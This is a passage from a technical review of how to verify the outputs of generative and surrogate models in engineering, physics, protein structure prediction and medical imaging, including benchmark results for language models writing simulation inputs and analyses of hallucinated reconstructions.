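Checking every design reduces the speed-up from 44.9 to 19.0, and counting only valid designs reduces it to about 11. This is well below N·p, which is 71 here, partly because generating a design takes nearly as long as checking it. A separate check also takes 1.67 seconds, almost four times as long as the average evaluation within the search.

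"Valid" is also a low standard here. A design fails if the simulation breaks down, if its compliance is more than double that of the directly optimised design, or if it exceeds its material allowance by more than 10% of the block's volume. Bringing a design close to the quality of the directly optimised one takes ten more steps with a conventional optimiser, which leaves a speed-up of 3.65. That is probably the fairest figure for an engineer who would otherwise run the full optimisation.

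The failure rates also depend on comparing each generated design with a directly optimised one, which a user would not have. One simulation can show whether a structure is stiff enough for its job, but not how close it comes to the best possible design.

Repeated attempts help less than they would if failures were independent. A single attempt failed 42.4% of the time, so two independent attempts would both fail 18% of the time. The actual failure rate for the better of two was 34.8%, probably because failures are concentrated in hard problems. For instance, problems with very little material had three times the failure rate of those with the most. Even with 32 attempts, about 20% of problems had no valid design among the ones selected. At 2.9 seconds each, 32 checked attempts would take about 93 seconds, longer than direct optimisation.

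Generating more designs can still produce a better one. According to *Trajectory-Aware Flow Matching for Topology Optimisation* (2026), the best of 100 generated designs can have lower compliance than a conventional optimiser's result. But finding it takes 100 simulations, close to the 124 evaluations in the direct search by Chen and colleagues.

A surrogate can give a larger speed-up when it replaces a longer search. In *SLIM*, Zhu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate to remove surplus material from the cells of a lattice without changing their stiffness. The conventional search took an average of 2,516 seconds and about 30,500 iterations per cell, while the surrogate took 0.5 seconds. They note that the 0.5 seconds excludes verification. If verification took five seconds, about 60 times as long as one iteration of the search, the speed-up would fall from 5,032 to about 460.

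However, about 9.5% of the surrogate's results failed their test, and because it makes only one prediction for each cell, running it again would be unlikely to help. If an engineer sent every failure back to the conventional search, the average time would rise to 244 seconds and the speed-up would fall to about 10. With this fallback, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of results that pass. An engineer who could keep the original, heavier cell after a failure would avoid the extra search time.

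### Slow generators and small problems

A slower generator can be the better choice if more of its designs are valid. Mazé and Ahmed (2022), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, introduced TopoDiff, a diffusion model that took 21.59 seconds to generate a flat structure on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. An earlier GAN took 0.06 seconds, but 46.8% of its designs contained unattached pieces of material, compared with 5.5% for TopoDiff.

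If designs without floating pieces count as valid, the formula (g + s)/p favours TopoDiff only when a check takes longer than about 28 seconds. A program can find floating pieces without a simulation, which helps the GAN. But TopoDiff also made fewer designs that were much too flexible. Compliance exceeded the reference by more than 30% in 2.6% of TopoDiff's designs and 10.1% of the GAN's.

Small problems may not need a generator. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) reports later tests on different hardware, in which TopoDiff took 4.79 seconds on the same size of grid and a conventional optimiser took 3.45. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, TopoDiff took 22 seconds and the optimiser 69. The newer model introduced in that paper took about half a second at either size. Adding ten optimiser steps brought its total to 0.64 seconds on the small grid and 3.28 on the large one, about 5 and 21 times faster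 than the conventional optimiser. On a harder set of problems, those ten steps reduced the failure rate from 39% to 16%.

The p in these formulas has to come from a physical test. *Deep generative models for engineering design* (Fan, 2026) reports that 93.5% of the bicycles drawn by a new diffusion model were plausible, compared with 83.4% for the model it was based on. These figures measure whether the picture shows a properly assembled bicycle, so a plausible bicycle could still have a frame too weak to ride.

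### Solver runs before the first output

These speed-ups leave out the solver runs that produced the training data. If training took T hours of computing, the speed-up over M outputs is

M·s / (T + M·(g + f·s)).

Suppose a surrogate was trained on 1,000 one-hour simulations, and an engineer checks 5% of its outputs by full simulation. After 10,000 outputs, the speed-up is 6.7, compared with 20 if the training simulations are not counted. After 1,000 outputs, the surrogate has not yet saved any time.

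In *Optimize Any Topology*, generating the training designs took 168 days on one high-end GPU and the final training run took 16. The paper calculates that the model would have to produce about 2.32 million designs to save as much computation as this used. It justifies the computation on the grounds that many processors can generate the data in parallel, and that the finished model gives fast optimisation to people without large computers. This is reasonable as an argument about access and waiting time, but it does not reduce the total computation.

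The dataset for the three-dimensional model by Chen and colleagues took about 51,800 GPU-hours. On the same type of GPU, direct optimisation averaged 86 seconds per design. Even if the model generated finished designs instantly, it would have to produce about 2.2 million of them to save as much GPU time as the dataset took. At a speed-up of 3.65, it would have to produce about three million.

Oommen and colleagues note that earlier generative models of turbulence needed 100 to 1,000 simulated flows for training, and that running those simulations offsets the benefit of fast generation. They trained their own forecaster on 160 snapshots from a single simulation.

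A learned screen adds to the total computation, because finding the labelled failures it learns from also requires solver runs. If 5% of a surrogate's outputs are bad, finding 500 failures by random checking takes about 10,000 simulations.

Mazé and Ahmed trained two networks to steer TopoDiff away from faults as it generated a design. One estimated compliance and the other recognised floating material. They used two shortcuts to obtain faulty designs for training. For the compliance network, they collected 42,000 non-optimal designs, 30,000 of which came from the unsteered diffusion model. They made the other 12,000 by adding a false load to the problem before running the conventional optimiser, which then produced a good structure for the wrong conditions. All 42,000 still needed a simulation to calculate their compliance. For the floating-material network, they added stray pieces to 35,000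 designs, which required no further simulation.

The steering reduced the share of designs with floating material from 6.6% to 5.5%. For familiar types of support, it made no significant difference to compliance, but for unfamiliar ones it cut the average compliance error from 22% to 18%.

### When the check is a formula

In some areas of physics, checking an output requires only a formula. One example is lattice field theory, which studies quantum fields on a grid of points. Each configuration x has a probability proportional to e^(−S(x)), where S(x) is a quantity called the action. A computer can evaluate S(x) fairly quickly. Producing configurations in the right proportions is harder, because conventional methods may need many small steps to get from one configuration to an independent one.

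A generative model can propose independent configurations directly. If its own probability density q(x) is known, physicists can correct its errors by giving each sample the weight

w(x) = e^(−S(x)) / q(x).

Samples that the model produces too often get a lower weight than those it produces too rarely. Suppose two states should be equally common, but a model produces the first 80% of the time. The weights are proportional to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first state and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. Among 1,000 samples, 800 × 0.625 and 200 × 2.5 both equal 500, so both states count equally in the weighted average.

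The price is some loss of precision. The effective number of samples is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is 640 in this example. If evaluating the action takes time e, and η is the effective share of samples (0.64 here), the average time per useful sample is (g + e)/η. Instead of weighting the samples, physicists can also accept or reject each proposal. A new configuration x′ replaces the current one x with probability min(1, w(x′)/w(x)), and otherwise the current one counts again.

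Particle physicists apply the same idea to collisions and call it neural importance sampling. Their theory gives a formula for the probability of each outcome, and a network learns to propose the more probable outcomes. The weights then correct for the network's errors.

The method requires the exact density q(x). Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, explain that normalising flows are well suited to this. A normalising flow is a network that transforms random noise z into an output x by steps that it can reverse exactly. If f is the reverse transformation, from x back to z, then

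q(x) = p_z(f(x)) · |det(∂f/∂x)|,

where p_z is the density of the noise and the determinant measures how much the transformation stretches or compresses space around x. GANs do not provide an exact density. Diffusion models can, but only through a costly calculation along the whole path from noise to output.

Reweighting also fails if the model never produces some possible outputs. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe this as a common fault of GANs, known as mode collapse. If the model in the example produced only the first state, all 1,000 samples would have the same weight, so the effective number of samples would be 1,000 even though half of the true distribution was missing.

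Small errors also compound in large systems. If a configuration had ten independent parts, each with the 80/20 error from the example, the effective share would be 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%. A thousand samples would then give an effective sample size of only about 12.

There is usually no such formula for the air flow around a wing. The governing equations determine the flow but do not assign a probability to each wrong answer. An engineer can substitute a generated flow into the equations and measure the residual, which takes much less computation than solving them. However, a small residual does not guarantee that the flow is close to the true one.

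## Which cheaper physical checks exist, and what do they miss?

Engineers can check an output with far less computing than a full simulation takes. They can test it against the governing equations or conservation laws, run the solver briefly or on a coarse grid, or use a network trained to predict errors. Each of these checks misses some serious errors.

### Equation residuals

A linear physical problem on a grid takes the form A u = b, where u lists the unknown values at the grid points, b lists the loads or sources, and the matrix A encodes the equation. For a generated field û, the residual is r = b − A û. Each row of A normally involves only one point and its neighbours, so a computer can find r in one pass over the grid. Solving for u takes longer because every point affects every other, and many solvers need hundreds or thousands of passes.

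The residual also limits the error e = u − û. Since A e = A u − A û = r,

e = A⁻¹ r, and therefore ‖e‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖r‖.

The norm ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which an error can exceed its residual, and it varies widely between problems. For example, when a stretched string of length 1 with fixed ends is under a steady load b, its displacement u satisfies −u″ = b in suitable units, and the factor is 1/π², or about 0.10. If the load oscillates, the vibration's amplitude u satisfies −u″ − k²u = b, where k is proportional to the frequency. At k² = 9.86, the frequency is within 0.05% of the string's natural frequency, and the factor is 1/(π² − 9.86), or about 104. If the residual is 0.01, the error is therefore at most about 0.001 under the steady load, but it can be as large as about 1 near resonance.

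The table shows the size of the residual that an error of height 1 leaves in each problem.

| Shape of the error | Steady load | Near resonance |
|---|---|---|
| One broad hump, sin(πx) | 9.87 | 0.0096 |
| Fine ripple, sin(10πx) | 987 | 977 |

Residuals can also cause false alarms. A ripple of height 0.001 leaves a residual of about 1 in either problem, roughly 100 times that of the broad hump near resonance. A threshold between the two would reject the field with the ripple, which is nearly perfect, and accept the field with the hump, which is useless.

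The bound assumes that û meets the boundary conditions. For steady heat flow through a uniform wall, the equation is u″ = 0. If one face is at 100 °C and the other at 0 °C, the temperature falls linearly from one face to the other. A uniform 50 °C also satisfies the equation exactly, but it is wrong by 50 degrees at both faces. The check must therefore cover the boundaries as well as the interior.

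Fluid flow is harder to check because its equations are nonlinear. The factor then depends on the flow itself, and there may be several steady solutions, all with a residual of zero. For an unsteady flow, a checker also needs frames close together in time to estimate how fast the flow is changing.

Guaranteeing an error bound requires ‖A⁻¹‖ or an upper limit on it. For a symmetric A, this means finding the eigenvalue closest to zero, which can take as much computing as several solves. An engineer who checks a thousand loads on one bridge can reuse the result, but a new bridge design changes A. Generative design benefits least from this reuse because it produces a new shape every time.

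An alternative is to calibrate a threshold on examples. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, do this for a simulated electricity grid run by three learned agents. One forecasts supply and demand, another estimates voltages, and a third, which may be a language model, controls batteries and renewable generators. The check replaces the full power-flow equations with a linear approximation,

v ≈ v_ref + S_p(p − p_ref) + S_q(q − q_ref).

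Here v is the list of voltages, p and q are the active and reactive power that enter the grid at each point, and "ref" marks a reference state. The matrices S_p and S_q give the sensitivity of the voltages to p and q. A neural network turns the mismatches among this model, the measurements and the agents' messages into scores, and the scores of correct messages set the threshold.

The check's false-alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the chosen level when no errors were injected. But calibrating false alarms does not limit misses, and the check missed most out-of-date messages whose numbers were consistent with one another. It also detected errors only about as well as the best of six simpler detectors.

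### Small residuals, wrong fields

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns directly from residuals. It takes a position as input and returns, for example, the temperature there. Training adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the governing equation at many sample points. A PINN usually represents a single solution and is not a generative model, but its failures show what a residual check can miss.

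Koyamada and Ohtani (2026), in *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation*, call such a failure "residual hallucination". In their simplest example, a PINN for steady heat conduction reached a residual near zero but gave a clearly wrong temperature field. A network trained on correct temperatures did much better. They attribute the failure to vanishing gradients, which left the training signal too weak to correct the network. They also cite earlier work in which the trained network satisfied the equation but not the boundary conditions, as in the example of the wall.

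Conversely, a residual check might reject a good surrogate, because the check depends on derivatives, which can be inaccurate even when the values are accurate. In another experiment, Koyamada and Ohtani trained networks on exact concentrations of a substance carried and spread by a flow, and varied the networks' size and activation function. These choices changed the error in the concentration but hardly changed the error in its second derivatives. Koyamada and Ohtani count accurate values with inaccurate derivatives as residual hallucination too.

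A model with a small average error can also have a serious fault. In a model of the magnetic field in a fusion device, field lines should stay on nested surfaces. Koyamada and Ohtani compared a standard PINN with a modified one that had a similar mean squared error. When they traced the field lines, the standard PINN's lines crossed the surfaces, while the modified one's stayed on them.

The modified network writes the solution as

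u(x) = Σ cᵢ φᵢ(x) + u_NN(x),

where every function φᵢ satisfies the equation exactly and a neural network u_NN supplies small corrections. This works naturally for linear equations such as the one for this magnetic field, because a sum of solutions is again a solution. That is not true of turbulent flow. The evidence is also mostly visual, so it does not show how often such faults occur.

### Laws built into the model

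Developers can also force every output to obey a physical law. Suppose a surrogate divides a pipe into 128 cells and predicts 1.28 kg too much gas in total. Subtracting 0.01 kg from every cell corrects the total with the smallest possible sum of squared changes. This is called a projection. The total is now exact, but the gas may still be in the wrong cells.

Singha (2025), in *Learning Under Laws*, uses projections to train a surrogate for Burgers' equation,

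∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

a simple model of how a wave steepens into a shock. The projections add about 10% to the computation. After one time step, the mean squared error was about 10⁻⁶ and the total mass was correct to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After 40 steps, the mass was still correct to within 10⁻⁹, but the mean squared error had grown about 290-fold. Singha calls this "lawful drift". Training the surrogate on runs of up to eight steps reduced the growth to about 36-fold.

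Singha also reports nearly perfect balance across shocks, but the measure used cannot fail. A jump from u₁ to u₂ should move at the speed s that satisfies

u₂²/2 − u₁²/2 = s(u₂ − u₁).

Singha sets s to (u₁ + u₂)/2, which makes the two sides equal for any u₁ and u₂. A shock of the wrong size would therefore pass. A useful test would measure how fast the predicted shock moves.

The method also enforced some laws more strictly than others. Training only penalised violations of the entropy condition, which rules out shocks that cannot occur in nature, and about 23% to 31% of cells still violated it, mostly by small amounts. All the reported figures are for Burgers' equation in one dimension, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that the solver "Eliminates Hallucinations" is too strong.

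Some errors would remain even if the physical constraints were enforced perfectly. Singha's domain is periodic, meaning its right end joins its left, so shifting a correct solution ten cells to the right preserves its mass, entropy and shock strength. The shifted field is still an exact solution of Burgers' equation, but for a different starting state. Similarly, a surrogate that returns the flow around a wing at 60 m/s when the specified speed was 50 m/s breaks no conservation law.

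Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, argue that developers should build constraints into a generator instead of filtering its outputs. In chip making, a mask is a stencil through which light prints a circuit, and it is useless if its lines are too thin to print. A filter can reject a bad mask, but the generator remains just as likely to produce another. A penalty during training makes violations less common but does not prevent them. Stronger methods use a simulator to steer each denoising step, or represent layouts in a way that makes violations impossible. In one photonics study the paper cites, steering reached the design target with about a third of the simulations that leading optimisers needed.

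Banad and Sharif's article reports no new experiments, and the studies it cites involve different tasks, so it does not establish how much each method helps. Mazé and Ahmed used faulty designs to train the networks that steer TopoDiff, which weakens the objection to filters, because that objection depends on developers discarding rejected designs. A layout can meet every printing rule and still produce a circuit that does not work. Banad and Sharif accept this and say that an independent solver or process test must remain mandatory before production.

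### Simulation code for the wrong problem

Language models can write the input files that specify what a solver computes. Residual checks do little to catch errors in these files, because a converged solver has already made the residual small for whatever equations the file contains, even if they are the wrong equations.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating heat, flow, deformation and other physics. Its benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, each with a reference input written by an expert. The table shows how many of each model's inputs ran, and how many of those contained at least one confirmed departure from the reference.

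| Model | Ran, out of 220 | Violated the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 30% |

The two GPT-6 models also wrote the intended specification before the code. All the GPT models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and every model had one attempt, so these rates may overstate the errors of a system that reasons and revises its work.

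Most of the mistakes affected the results. The first three models produced 180 runnable inputs with violations, of which 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 a wrong boundary condition. Song and colleagues solved a subset of 98 cases and compared the results with the reference solutions. Of 63 inputs with violations, 56 gave a result more than 1% off, compared with 6 of 48 inputs that passed every check. The median relative error for inputs with violations was 1.93, close to the error of 2 that a field with the right shape but the opposite sign would have.

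Song and colleagues' check finds these mistakes without running the solver. A MOOSE input lists every term of the equations as a separate object, so a program can reconstruct the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones. The program first puts both versions into a standard form, so that splitting a diffusion term into two halves doesn't affect the comparison. It then marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved.

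In tests, the check accepted all 962 rewrites of the expert inputs that kept the physics the same, while a direct comparison of the files' contents wrongly flagged 742 of them. The check also flagged 1,286 of 1,313 edits that changed the physics. It accepted none of the other 27, which it left unresolved or could not reconstruct. The check does not test whether the grid is fine enough or whether the solver has converged.

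A user who asks a model to write a simulation normally has no expert version to compare it with. The model can write its own specification, but then the check enforces any misunderstanding in it. When GPT-5.4 mini repaired its simulation inputs using reports from a check against its own specification, 35 got worse. In 28 of those cases, the report had flagged a conflict with a mistaken specification, and the model changed the input to match it. With the expert specification, the report helped all four tested models more than asking them to check their own work. Experts also make mistakes. A revision of the benchmark corrected 38 terms in 34 of the references.

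### Coarse and shortened solver runs

If the engineer specifies the problem correctly, running the solver on a coarser grid gives an independent answer to it. Doubling the grid spacing in three dimensions leaves one eighth as many cells. Many solvers can then also double the time step, which makes the total reduction in work 16-fold. Quadrupling the spacing reduces the work 256-fold, so a one-hour simulation would take about 14 seconds.

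The coarse run also has errors. With many common methods, the error grows with the square of the grid spacing, so an error of 0.1% on the fine grid becomes about 1.6% when the spacing quadruples. The comparison could detect a surrogate that is 10% off but not one that is 1% off. It would also miss a thin shock or a small vortex that fits inside one coarse cell. If the surrogate was trained on coarse simulations, both could have the same error.

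Another option is to start the full solver from the generated field, which is called a warm start. If each pass of the solver reduces the error by 10%, and the solver stops when the error is one millionth of the field's size, starting with a 100% error takes about 131 passes and starting with a 1% error takes about 87. A generated field with a 1% error therefore saves only about a third of the work.

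Running only a few solver passes and measuring how far the field moves takes much less computing, but basic solvers correct broad errors slowly. For the string under a steady load, on a grid of 100 intervals, one simple method reduces the broad hump in the table by only about 0.025% per pass. Ten passes would barely change a field that was badly wrong in this way, although they would quickly smooth out sharp ripples. A coarse run shows broad errors better, so the two checks complement each other.

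Warm starts have another weakness when a problem has several solutions. Song and colleagues warn that the starting guess can determine which one a nonlinear solver finds. For example, a thin strip under compression can buckle to the left or the right. If a surrogate predicts the wrong side, a solver that starts from that prediction will probably converge to the same side and appear to confirm the prediction.

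A forecaster could check a generated weather map by running the solver from it for a short simulated time. If the pressure and temperature are inconsistent, the simulated air will adjust abruptly in the first few steps. The check needs a complete starting state, and the eight quantities SEEDS provides are not enough. It would also miss a map that is coherent but shows the wrong day.

A learned score can determine when the solver runs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States describes plans to use a failure detector called PAGER inside large simulations. A surrogate would handle the small-scale calculations, and if PAGER flagged a time step, the original physics code would compute that step instead. The simulation could then recover without restarting, but any failure that PAGER missed would carry over into later steps.

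### Learned confidence in AlphaFold 3

The best-documented use of learned confidence is in AlphaFold 3, a generative model that generates false compact folds in disordered regions of proteins. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, is not generative and tends to represent these regions as long ribbons, which biologists can recognise. To reduce the false folds, Abramson and colleagues used cross-distillation: they trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a related older model that usually represents disordered regions as extended loops.

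They also trained a part of the network, the confidence head, to predict errors. Diffusion training covers only one denoising step at a time, so it does not produce a complete structure to compare with an experimental one. The researchers therefore had the model generate complete structures during training, using fewer and larger steps, and compared them with experimental structures. The confidence head learned from these comparisons to estimate the errors in a new structure. One of its outputs, pLDDT, scores each atom from 0 to 100 according to how accurately the model is likely to have placed it relative to its neighbours. Other outputs estimate errors in the relative positions of more distant parts.

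AlphaFold 3 normally generates 25 candidate structures, five from each of five random seeds, and returns the highest-ranked one. The ranking combines predicted accuracy with two physical criteria. It penalises overlapping atoms, and it favours structures with more surface exposed to the surrounding water, because disordered regions tend to be loose.

Rathkopf sees this as an example of a reliable workflow around a model that still hallucinates. Ranking removes some bad structures, and low pLDDT scores mark doubtful regions in the structure that remains. Because the confidence head was trained on comparisons with experiments, it can catch some of the generator's errors.

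Abramson and colleagues tested the confidence scores on structures released after the training data, and found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy. They also tested the predictions of disorder on a separate benchmark, CAID 2. They report that invented structure typically has very low confidence. Rathkopf adds that the top-ranked structures got better as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that the ranking tracks accuracy. But Abramson and colleagues saw a large improvement from more candidates only for antibodies bound to their targets, where it continued up to 1,000 seeds.

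The physical penalties did not remove every violation. Many molecules have mirror-image forms that behave differently in the body, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes builds the wrong one. For a test on small molecules bound to proteins, the researchers divided a candidate's ranking score by 100 if the molecule had this fault or overlapped the protein. The chosen structures still had a mirror-image error 4.4% of the time. A candidate with neither fault would nearly always outrank a penalised one, so in most of these cases AlphaFold 3 probably produced none.

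Later studies found larger problems. *Fold or flop* (2026) examined AlphaFold 2's predictions for 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disorder. In some groups of proteins, AlphaFold 2 predicted regular structure, mostly long helices, for up to 80% of the disordered residues, and standard quality scores did not distinguish this false structure from real structure. If AlphaFold-Multimer has the same tendency, cross-distillation could pass it on to AlphaFold 3. Gopalan and Narayanan, who studied AlphaFold 3, call for measures of hallucination beyond pLDDT.

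Sugars are particularly difficult. Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, inspected 900 AlphaFold 3 models of 15 sugar chains and found chemical errors in 85.8%. This is not directly comparable with the overall rate of 4.4%, which covers many kinds of molecule and only the top-ranked candidates. Luthfi and colleagues counted each seed separately, and deliberately included sugars on their own or with proteins that do not bind them. Still, the gap is so large that the overall rate is a poor guide for sugars.

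Luthfi and colleagues also tested Boltz-1x, an open model that steers generation away from physical violations. It reduced the share of predicted structures with errors to 22.6% and mirror-image errors to 1%. However, 22.1% of its structures had misshapen sugar units, compared with 0.9% of AlphaFold 3's. Giving AlphaFold 3 an explicit list of the bonds between sugar units removed every error of the original kinds in the 13 chains tested this way. But all of those structures lacked an atom at the end of the chain, so two molecules that differed only there came out identical. The researchers found these faults mainly by eye, and they warn that automated checks can misjudge sugars.

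A plausible position for a small molecule is also weak evidence that the surrounding protein is right. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* (Obendorf, Doering and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three other models, mainly on structures released after all four had finished training. The models often placed the molecule correctly but got the protein's shape wrong. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* reviews two other large benchmarks and reports that success depends strongly on similarity to the training data.

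Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested more directly whether predictions respond to physical changes. They altered the amino acids that hold a small molecule in a protein's known binding site. One change filled the site with bulky amino acids, which should have pushed the molecule out. They applied three such changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put the molecule in the same position in 42% to 52%.

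Some of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which a simple geometric check would catch. Others had no obvious clash and scored well on confidence, even though the interactions that should hold the molecule in place were gone. Masters and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on patterns from their training data. They did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, and some with milder changes might still bind the molecule weakly, but binding is hard to believe where bulky amino acids fill the site.

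## Can measured data expose a hallucinated reconstruction?

Medical and scientific imaging pose inverse problems, in which a program has to recover the true image x from the measured data y = A(x) + n, where A is the measuring process and n is noise. Anyone who knows A can apply it to the program's output x̂ and compare the result with y. This test uses data about the actual object, unlike a test against physical laws.

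Suppose an image has two pixels and the instrument records only their sum, 4, with an error of at most 0.1. The reconstruction (3, 2) sums to 5, so it must be wrong. But (3, 1) and (1, 3) both sum to 4, and the measurement gives no reason to prefer either. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to an image leaves the sum unchanged. These multiples form the null space of the measurement matrix A.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners record an image's spatial frequencies one line at a time, and skipping lines shortens the scan. Any pattern made up only of the skipped frequencies has no effect on the recorded data. If 1 patient in 100 has a certain cyst, and the data would be the same with or without it, a patient's chance of having it is still 1 in 100 after the scan. A reconstruction without the cyst will usually be right because the cyst is rare, but the scan provides no evidence that the cyst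 is absent.

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) proposes one map for errors that affect the measurement and another for errors that do not. Making the second map requires knowing the part of the true object that does not affect the measurement, so researchers can make it only in tests where they already know the true object.

### False features in brain scans

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) tested how well a detector finds both kinds of error. They needed labelled examples, but when two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, they agreed little more than by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore created examples by generating hallucinations themselves.

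They started from diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a standard method that adds a correction to each denoising step of a diffusion model, moving the image towards agreement with y. They then altered one to three patches in each image, each 16 to 24 pixels wide:

- To make features that conflict with the measurement, they reversed the correction inside the patches.
- To make features that fit the measurement, they kept the correction and also pushed the patches away from the true image. They did this both in pixel values and in the features that a pretrained vision network extracts.

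The researchers stopped pushing for the last ten steps so that the diffusion model could smooth the edges, and a program rejected any image that did not fit its intended category. The true images were 1,450 slices of healthy adult brains, which they degraded to imitate a low-field MRI scanner. The dataset has 4,350 images, with one ordinary reconstruction and one hallucination of each kind per slice. Two experts viewed a mix of hallucinated and ordinary reconstructions and told them apart with 50.5% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

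The detector is a neural network that receives y and x̂ but not the true image. The table shows its AUROC and the average squared error inside the altered patches.

| Test images | Error in the measurement | Error in the image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPS reconstructions | 0.006 | 0.022 | – |
| Features that conflict with y | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.91 |
| Features that fit y | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.77 |
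| Real reconstructions by three other models | – | – | 0.73 |

The features in the third row fit y better than the ordinary reconstructions do, so comparing A(x̂) with y could not have revealed them. The network must have relied on how the reconstruction looks, perhaps including traces of the synthesis that the experts did not notice. Real reconstructions would not contain those traces, which may partly explain the lower score of 0.73. As with text detectors, that score is too low to justify rejecting outputs automatically.

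The score of 0.91 is harder to judge, because Kim and colleagues do not report how well a direct comparison of A(x̂) with y would have done. It would probably have done well, since these features raised the measurement error more than sixfold. Kim and colleagues also say they trained the network on all 4,350 images, so it is unclear how they kept the 702 synthetic test images separate. Because the dataset contains only healthy brains, it cannot show whether the detector would flag a false or missing tumour.

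Common measures of image quality can miss these errors even when the true image is available. LPIPS, which compares how similar two images look to a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.51 for features that conflict with y and 0.50 for those that fit it. It averages over the whole image, so a small false structure hardly changes the score. A new measure by Kim and colleagues gives the most weight to the patches that differ most. Its best version reached an AUROC of 0.79 on the real reconstructions.

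In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration also compare small patches. They show a computed tomography (CT) image in which a neural network turned one continuous loop of bowel into two, an error that became clear only beside the normal-resolution scan. Their method measures how well each patch matches a reference scan at different spatial frequencies and flags patches where the match fails at too low a frequency. The reference must be a fully sampled scan, so the method suits testing a reconstruction program before hospitals use it, but not checking a patient's only scan.

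### How large an invisible error can be

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove limits that apply to every reconstruction method, generative or not. They assume that the measuring process A is continuous and that the noise is additive and stays below a known bound ε. They also assume that each reconstruction x̂ is consistent, meaning that A(x̂) is within ε of the measured data y, and realistic, meaning that x̂ is in a specified set of plausible images.

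A false detail d in a consistent reconstruction must then satisfy

‖A(x + d) − A(x)‖ ≤ 2ε.

This holds because the true image and the reconstruction both predict measurements within ε of y, so their predictions are within 2ε of each other. In the two-pixel example, ε is 0.1, so a false detail can change the sum by at most 0.2, but it can still move any amount of brightness from one pixel to the other.

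The size of the possible error depends on the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that could have produced y. Its diameter is the greatest distance between two of its members. If pixel values cannot be negative and there is no noise, every image from (4, 0) to (0, 4) fits a measured sum of 4, and the diameter is √32, or about 5.7. The reconstruction (2, 2) is at most about 2.8 from the true image, while any other choice could be further away. In general, no method that returns one image can guarantee an error below half the diameter.

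A program that must return a realistic image can't always return the middle one either. If every real object has one pixel at 3 and the other at 1, then (2, 2) is unrealistic. The program has to choose between (3, 1) and (1, 3), and if it chooses the wrong one, its error is the full diameter.

The main theorem of Iagaru and colleagues shows that if a method's reconstructions are realistic, consistent and close to one another, then for any size below half the diameter, the method will hallucinate a detail of that size for at least one image in the feasible set. The same is true of a method whose output barely changes when the noise changes. Better training cannot remove this limit. Avoiding it requires shrinking the feasible set by changing the measurement, reducing the noise or knowing more about which images are realistic.

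This is a worst-case result. It does not establish how often the method will fail, and a method the theorem applies to could still be right for nearly every patient. The theorem also does not apply to a program that returns both (3, 1) and (1, 3), because those reconstructions are far apart.

Iagaru and colleagues trained the same network to sharpen blurred images of handwritten digits at three noise levels. They found no hallucinations in 100 test images without noise, some at the middle level, and more severe and more frequent ones at the highest. Without noise, no two digits in the dataset had exactly the same blurred version, so the network could in principle distinguish them all.

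### Assessing detail without the true image

Iagaru and colleagues offer two ways to find out how far a measurement constrains the image. The first, which doesn't involve the reconstruction program, searches a collection of images for those that would have produced the measurement y to within the noise, then picks the two that differ most. Half the distance between them is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any method, and a person can look at the pair to see whether the difference matters.

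This search needs a collection large enough to contain near matches. It failed on more than 16,500 MRI brain slices because even the closest pairs of measurements differed by more than noise. It worked on satellite images after the researchers cut 179 pairs of sharp and blurred images into more than 160,000 small patches. For one patch in the middle of a forest, a piece of farmland also fitted the low-resolution data, though a person might rule it out from the surroundings.

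Their other method tests a single detail in a finished reconstruction. A radiologist might ask whether the program could have missed a cyst. The procedure has four steps:

1. Check that the reconstruction is realistic and fits y.
2. Take a cyst from another scan and calculate the change that would insert it into the reconstruction.
3. Remove the part of that change that would alter the measurement.
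4. Add what remains to the reconstruction, blend the edges and look at the result.

If the edited image still shows a convincing cyst, the measurement cannot show whether the patient has one. If removing the visible part makes the cyst unconvincing, the measurement does constrain it. In the two-pixel example, adding 2 to the first pixel is the change (2, 0), whose invisible part is (1, −1). Adding that part to the reconstruction (2, 2) gives (3, 1), which still sums to 4. Pasting a flat area over a feature instead tests whether the program could have invented that feature.

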